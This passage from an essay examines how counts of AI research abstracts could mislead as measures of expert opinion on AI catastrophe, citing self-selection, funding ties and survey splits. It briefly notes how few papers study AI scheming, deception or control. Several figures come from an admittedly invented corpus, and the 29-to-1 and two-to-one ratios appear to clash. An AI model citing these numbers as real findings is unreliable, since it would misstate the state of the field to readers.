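There are good reasons to doubt that the 9,700 abstracts leave the question out because everyone regards it as settled. AI researchers disagree about much more basic matters. In the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, 51 percent agreed that artificial general intelligence was inevitable, 24 percent disagreed and 25 percent did neither. Respondents who thought it inevitable were more likely to name existential risk or alignment as their greatest worry, by 5 percent to 1 percent. Most of these respondents could write a paper on computer vision without revealing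 their views on either subject.

Researchers who consider an AI catastrophe far-fetched also have less reason to write about it and will usually work on something else. A paper arguing that a catastrophe won't happen would be hard to support with an experiment, and machine learning conferences mostly publish methods and measurements.

When doubters do write about AI risk, they often publish outside the research literature. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical analysis of the sceptics' case, cites articles from the Guardian, Noema and MIT Technology Review. A count of conference papers would miss these articles, but it would also miss essays like Flint's on the other side, so it's unclear which way leaving out popular writing would bias the count.

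Applying the earlier correction for Anderegg's list to the invented corpus shows how much self-selection could matter. Among papers that take a position, 290 accept the claim and 10 reject it, or 29 to 1. If each author writes one paper, and researchers who accept the claim are 20 times as likely as doubters to write one that takes a position, the true odds among researchers are 29 to 20, so 59 percent accept it. If they are 50 times as likely, only 37 percent do. Nobody knows the real ratio, but a large one is plausible because researchers who see an emergency have more reason to write about it than those who see nothing to study.

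Funding can add to the effect. According to *How much of ML research is about AI safety?*, 120 of the safety papers credit Open Philanthropy, far more than any other philanthropic funder. A foundation concerned about catastrophe will tend to support people who share that concern, and applicants have an incentive to mention it.

This influence may be getting weaker. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had ties to a safety organisation or funder on the post's list, but in 2026 only 150 of 954 did. By its own estimate, the post missed about a tenth of the ties to organisations, too few to explain the change. Most of the growth is therefore coming from people outside the dedicated safety groups. They may have entered the field because the evidence persuaded them, companies need safer products, or the subject became fashionable, but a count of papers doesn't show which.

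### Results that do not depend on the denominator

The most useful finding that doesn't depend on how the percentage is calculated would probably be a comparison between authors whose papers take no position and authors whose papers do. If both groups gave similar probabilities of catastrophe when asked, self-selection would matter much less than the calculation above allows. If the first group's median were 1 percent and the second's 20 percent, the papers would be a poor guide to opinion in the field. Non-response could distort this comparison too, so the team would have to follow up persistently with a random sample of authors.

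Papers that reject the argument would also be informative. Ten of them wouldn't be enough to show how many researchers have doubts, but readers could check whether they contain evidence against a particular step, such as an experiment in which more capable systems became easier to control. One strong result of that kind should count for more than a hundred abstracts that mention extinction in their first sentence.

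Among nearly 70,000 conference papers, Silva found 14 on scheming and deception and two on control. Unless the classification missed a great many, these conferences had published little direct research on whether AI systems would deceive their developers, or on how to contain them if they did. The percentage of papers endorsing the risk would not change this, whether it was 2.9 or 97.

Researchers could also repeat the count each year with the same rules and raters, and compare papers with and without ties to safety organisations. If endorsement rose equally in both groups, funding would be an unlikely explanation for the rise. The number of papers that take a position would rise anyway as the field grows, so the team should track the ratio of explicit endorsements to explicit rejections. In the invented corpus that ratio is two to one. A rise to ten to one over several years, with the same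 kinds of authors and journals, would suggest that opinion had changed, though neither ratio measures what share of AI researchers accept the claim.
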